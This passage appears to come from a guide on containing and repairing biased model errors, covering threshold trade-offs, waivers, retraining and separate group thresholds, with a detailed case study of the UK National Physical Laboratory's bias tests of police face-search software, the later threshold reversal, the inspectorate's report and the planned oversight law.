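| Roll back to the previous version | Hours | Groups that the new version served better | The old version may fail too |
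| Move the decision threshold for everyone | Hours | People in every group who suffer from the opposite error | It may break other limits |
| Set a separate threshold for the group | Days | People in the group who suffer from the opposite error | It is often illegal |
| Retrain with more weight on the group | Weeks or months | Possibly every other group | It needs enough data on the group |
| Grant a time-limited waiver | Never, by itself | The group | It tends to become permanent |

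Staff review is often the best way to contain wrongful refusals. In 100,000 payments, the model flags 448 from new accounts, of which 324 are honest. Checking all 448 takes about 37 hours at five minutes each. If staff clear nine out of ten of the honest ones, the bank wrongly refuses 32 payments instead of 324, or 1.8% of the group's honest payments. The model still breaks its limit, so staff have to keep checking until someone repairs it. Missed frauds are much harder to contain because they are among the 1,552 new-account payments the model let through, and checking all of those would take another 129 hours.

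Suspending the model is quicker, and some organisations do it before anyone forces them to. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. If the bank suspends its model, it has to decide what happens to payments in the meantime. If it lets them all through, it also lets through the 124 frauds that the model would have caught among new accounts. Refusing them all would leave the group worse off than before.

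A rollback makes sense when the breach began with an update. The bank can do it quickly only if it has kept the old version in working order. It should test that version on recent cases first, because the old model may break the same limit if customers' behaviour has changed since the update.

A waiver lets the model keep running in breach of its limit. This can be right when every alternative is worse for the same group, for example when a hospital's only other option is a slower process that misses more of the group's illnesses. Because the group bears all the harm from the excess errors, the waiver needs an expiry date, a temporary limit that the model meets, and extra protection for the group in the meantime. Someone other than the model's owner should sign it, and nobody should be able to renew it without new evidence.

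### Repairs that move the errors to someone else

Moving the decision threshold is quick and easy, but in every group it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The National Physical Laboratory measured this effect in its test of the British police's face-search software, described below. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. White people gained almost nothing, since their rate was already 0.04%, but their miss rate, the share of people the software failed to find, rose from 1.3% to 3.1%. Raising the threshold again to 0.90 eliminated false positives for Black women, but by then the miss rate for Black men had risen from 1.1% to 17%.

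Those misses mostly harm people who aren't in the photo. A suspect may benefit when the software misses him, but his victim's case may stay unsolved. Police also use such searches to identify missing and dead people, and a failed search harms their families.

Retraining can avoid such trades if the model did badly because it had too few examples of the group. The team can collect more examples, or it can have the training program count each error on a new account as five errors. New accounts make 2% of payments, so the second method raises their share of the total weight to about 9%. The model may then become less accurate on other accounts. Suppose the false positive rate falls from 18% to 10% for new accounts and rises from 1.4% to 1.6% for all others. In 100,000 payments, the model then flags 144 fewer honest payments from new accounts but 194 more from other accounts. Most people would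 probably still consider this an improvement, despite the higher total, because one small group no longer gets so many of the false alarms.

A repair for one group is acceptable only if the other groups stay within their limits. A team that retests only the repaired group, such as new accounts, won't know whether they do. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, reduced false alarms but made the system miss far more male pedestrians. The team could see this because it had broken down its results by type of pedestrian.

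### A separate threshold for each group

Setting a separate threshold for the failing group avoids missing more people in the other groups. By the laboratory's figures, police could keep 0.80 for White people and use 0.85 for Asian and Black people. The false positive rate would then be at most 0.6% for each ethnic group, and the software would find 98.7% of White people, compared with 96.9% if the threshold were 0.85 for everyone.

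Supporters of separate thresholds argue that the same score can mean different things in different groups. If a score of 0.82 is almost always a true match for a White face but often a false one for a Black woman's face, a single threshold lets Black women come under suspicion on weaker evidence. Opponents reply that separate thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. A White man who came under suspicion with a score of 0.82 could complain that a Black man with the same score would not have become a suspect.

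Since 1991, Title VII has barred American employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose test rejects too many able women therefore can't lower the pass mark for women alone, though it can look for a better test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, but it lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age as long as being 62 or over doesn't count against an applicant. American public bodies also have to satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, under which courts accept racial classifications only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

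In Britain, treating someone less favourably because of race or sex is direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, and a good motive is generally no defence. The rules are looser for age, where an organisation can try to justify the difference, and for disability, where it may treat disabled people more favourably than others. The Act also permits proportionate "positive action" to reduce a group's disadvantage, but this probably does not cover a race-specific decision threshold.

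A practical objection is also that the software has to know someone's group before it can apply that group's threshold. Police searching for an unknown person would need a program to guess the person's ethnicity from a photo, and wrong guesses would put people under the wrong threshold.

It is often safer to base the threshold on whatever causes the errors. A bank can use a separate threshold for new accounts, because account age isn't a protected characteristic, but it should check whether the change disadvantages young people or recent immigrants. For face searches, the threshold could depend on image quality. The laboratory notes that scores change with it and that police may need to adjust the threshold accordingly.

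### How the laboratory tested the police software

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photos that police took of people in custody. Police forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test. An officer uploads an image, such as one from a security camera or phone, and Cognitec's software returns a list of the most similar faces. A false positive puts an innocent person's photo on that list, which could make them a suspect.

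The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some photos were in the style of custody photos, and others were selfies or pictures from phones and digital cameras. To build a searchable database, the laboratory added about 180,000 real custody photos, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women, and Asian, Black and White men).

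It then ran two kinds of search. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photo of the same volunteer, so the software should have found it. In the other 3,914, the volunteer wasn't in the database, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false positive. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns a list of faces when the right person isn't in the database.

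These conditions were easier than those in real police work. The volunteers' photos were generally clear, while many of the photos police use come from security cameras. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test. The laboratory's later *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a different product, notes that when false positives are rare, they rise in proportion to the number of faces searched. False positives are therefore probably much more common in practice than in the earlier test, although multiplying its rates by 100 would be unreliable because the real database has a different mix of people.

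### Three definitions of "equitable"

The laboratory gave three alternative conditions under which it would consider the software equitable.

- Performance doesn't vary between groups, for example because there are no false positives at the chosen threshold.
- Performance varies, but the variation isn't statistically significant.
- The variation makes no real difference to the people affected when police use the system in practice.

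None of the three conditions sets a maximum error rate for any group, so a system that wrongly matched 30% of people in every group would meet the first. The second is easier to meet with fewer volunteers, for the reasons given in the section on wording a requirement. The third is closest to what people care about, but it doesn't specify how large a difference would matter, so two testers could disagree about the same result.

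The laboratory changed its approach in the Corsight test, which covered live cameras. Any statistically significant variation now had to be inconsequential for the people affected, and the laboratory took into account police guidance that false alerts should usually be below 1 in 1,000. It judged the system not equitable at one setting because the variation was significant and the worst-off group had more than 1 false alert in 1,000. This approach is much closer to a group limit, but it still allows any variation that isn't significant to pass. At a stricter setting that the laboratory called equitable, only three volunteers triggered a false alert, too few to compare groups.

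### What the test found

The table shows the results for the police software at three thresholds.

| | False positives at 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 | Correctly identified at 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
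| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At 0.80, the differences in false positives between White people and the other two ethnic groups were statistically significant, as was the difference between Black women and Black men. The false positive rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

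At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found only 87% of the Black people it should have found, compared with 98% of the Asian people. By the laboratory's first definition, the system was equitable in false positives but not in how often it found the right person, because those differences were statistically significant.

The middle setting is the hardest to judge. At 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White people, and the laboratory considered the variation between groups too small to count as significant. But 1.2% is only about seven searches, and because the same face tends to cause repeated false matches, those searches may have involved very few of the 60 Black women in the test. Allowing for this repetition, a rough upper confidence bound on the true rate is 4%. The test therefore doesn't establish whether Black women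 have a higher rate at 0.85 or whether their rate is below 2%.

The laboratory also examined whose photos would appear on the lists. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and White men 4%. When the laboratory changed the mix of searches to match police arrests, their shares became 9% and 29%. It concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the software. That is true of the totals, but Black women made up about 1% of the arrests, so they were still heavily overrepresented among the false matches.

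### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes what happened next, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Police chiefs were told in September 2024 that the software was biased. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

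The forces argued that they were losing investigative leads, and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". A lead that seems weak can still solve a serious crime, and if the system works as intended, an officer can discard a wrong face in seconds. The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match, and that the result is intelligence, not evidence.

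Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey, "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights." He asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He pointed out that wrong matches waste police time as well as harming the people misidentified.

The dispute depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.90 kept about 93% of the correct matches found at 0.80. If real police photos were as clear as the laboratory's and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, then at most about 15% of searches could have produced a correct match before the change, since only 14% produced any match after it. The police would then have lost correct matches in at most about 1% of searches. The rest of the 42-percentage-point drop would have been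 searches that returned only wrong faces.

Real photos are often worse, though, and a blurred image of the right person may score below a high threshold. The police could therefore have lost far more correct matches than this calculation suggests. They could have found out by taking photos of known people from a few hundred solved cases and running each one at both thresholds. Wilding and Boffey don't mention such a check.

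In effect, the reversal was a waiver with no expiry date. Police had contained the harm by raising the threshold, then lowered it again before they had another fix. They could have tried a threshold between the two, or kept the higher one for routine searches and allowed the lower one for serious crimes, with a second, independent check of each match. They could also have asked for newer software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the version in use dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had updated its algorithm several times since.

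Instead, police kept running face searches, with encouragement from their own inspectors. In 2025, after police chiefs had learned of the bias, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary urged forces to "fully exploit" the searches and to run one before closing any investigation with a suitable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

### From publication to the inspectors' report

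The Home Office received the laboratory's final report in April 2025 and published it on 4 December. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

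The Home Office said that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Both the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But according to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police's setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. The laboratory found that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, the false positive rate for Black women was 38.5%.

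According to the police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match, so the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the human checks were working. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the government asked the inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

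The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a newspaper's account of the report. Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers' reliance on the results led to "inappropriate investigative action". Officers had also uploaded blurred photos and photos with several faces, which make the results less reliable.

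These findings undermine the main defence of the lower threshold. Human checks can contain a model's errors only if the people doing them know the model may be wrong, and some of these investigators apparently didn't. The inspectors also found that police had kept custody photos they should have deleted, so the software could wrongly match people who shouldn't have been in the database.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, adds that police didn't always log their searches. Without a complete log, nobody can calculate a group's error rate or find the people affected by wrong matches. CaraComp also gives the inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026, when police made 291,341 searches and 74% produced at least one possible match, up from 56% before the threshold was raised in 2024. The two percentages may count searches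 differently, but police seem unlikely to have returned to the higher threshold.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs' council, replied that the police remain committed to using the technology responsibly. He welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that treating matches as evidence "significantly increases the risk" of arresting innocent people.

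### The replacement software and the planned law

The Home Office's main fix is new software from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software made no errors of either kind at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's. The laboratory used the same volunteers, so the comparison is fair, and the new software is clearly much better on these photos.

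The perfect score covered 401 people, but only 60 of them were Black women, so the upper confidence bound on the share of Black women who cause false matches is still about 5%. The laboratory also found the error-free range of thresholds using the same photos that produced the perfect score, so police need to confirm the range on new photos, preferably poor images from security cameras.

Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a much stricter threshold, the new software found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women, whereas the old software at 0.90 had missed Black men more often than Black women. Replacing a model can therefore change which group has the highest error rate, even when the new model is better overall.

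The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the software has settings at which performance doesn't vary significantly between groups. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called the software "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", a stronger claim than the test supports.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the software to start operating in 2026, but it now says forces can begin using it in 2027, about three years after the first warning. It has promised to monitor the software's accuracy and fairness in use, but any change to the national settings will be a matter of "operational policy" for the police to consider. The police could therefore reverse an unpopular threshold again unless the new law prevents it.

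The government announced its plans for that law on 4 November 2026. Police technologies would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The government and a new watchdog would set standards in a legal code of practice, and in extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles.

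An injunction would let the watchdog suspend a failing system, which nobody outside the police and the Home Office did in 2024. But the announcement doesn't set a maximum error rate for any group or require police to tell the watchdog when a test finds a problem. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans but asks who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, how national standards will emerge and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. He expects the answers in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not put before Parliament when he commented on 17 November.
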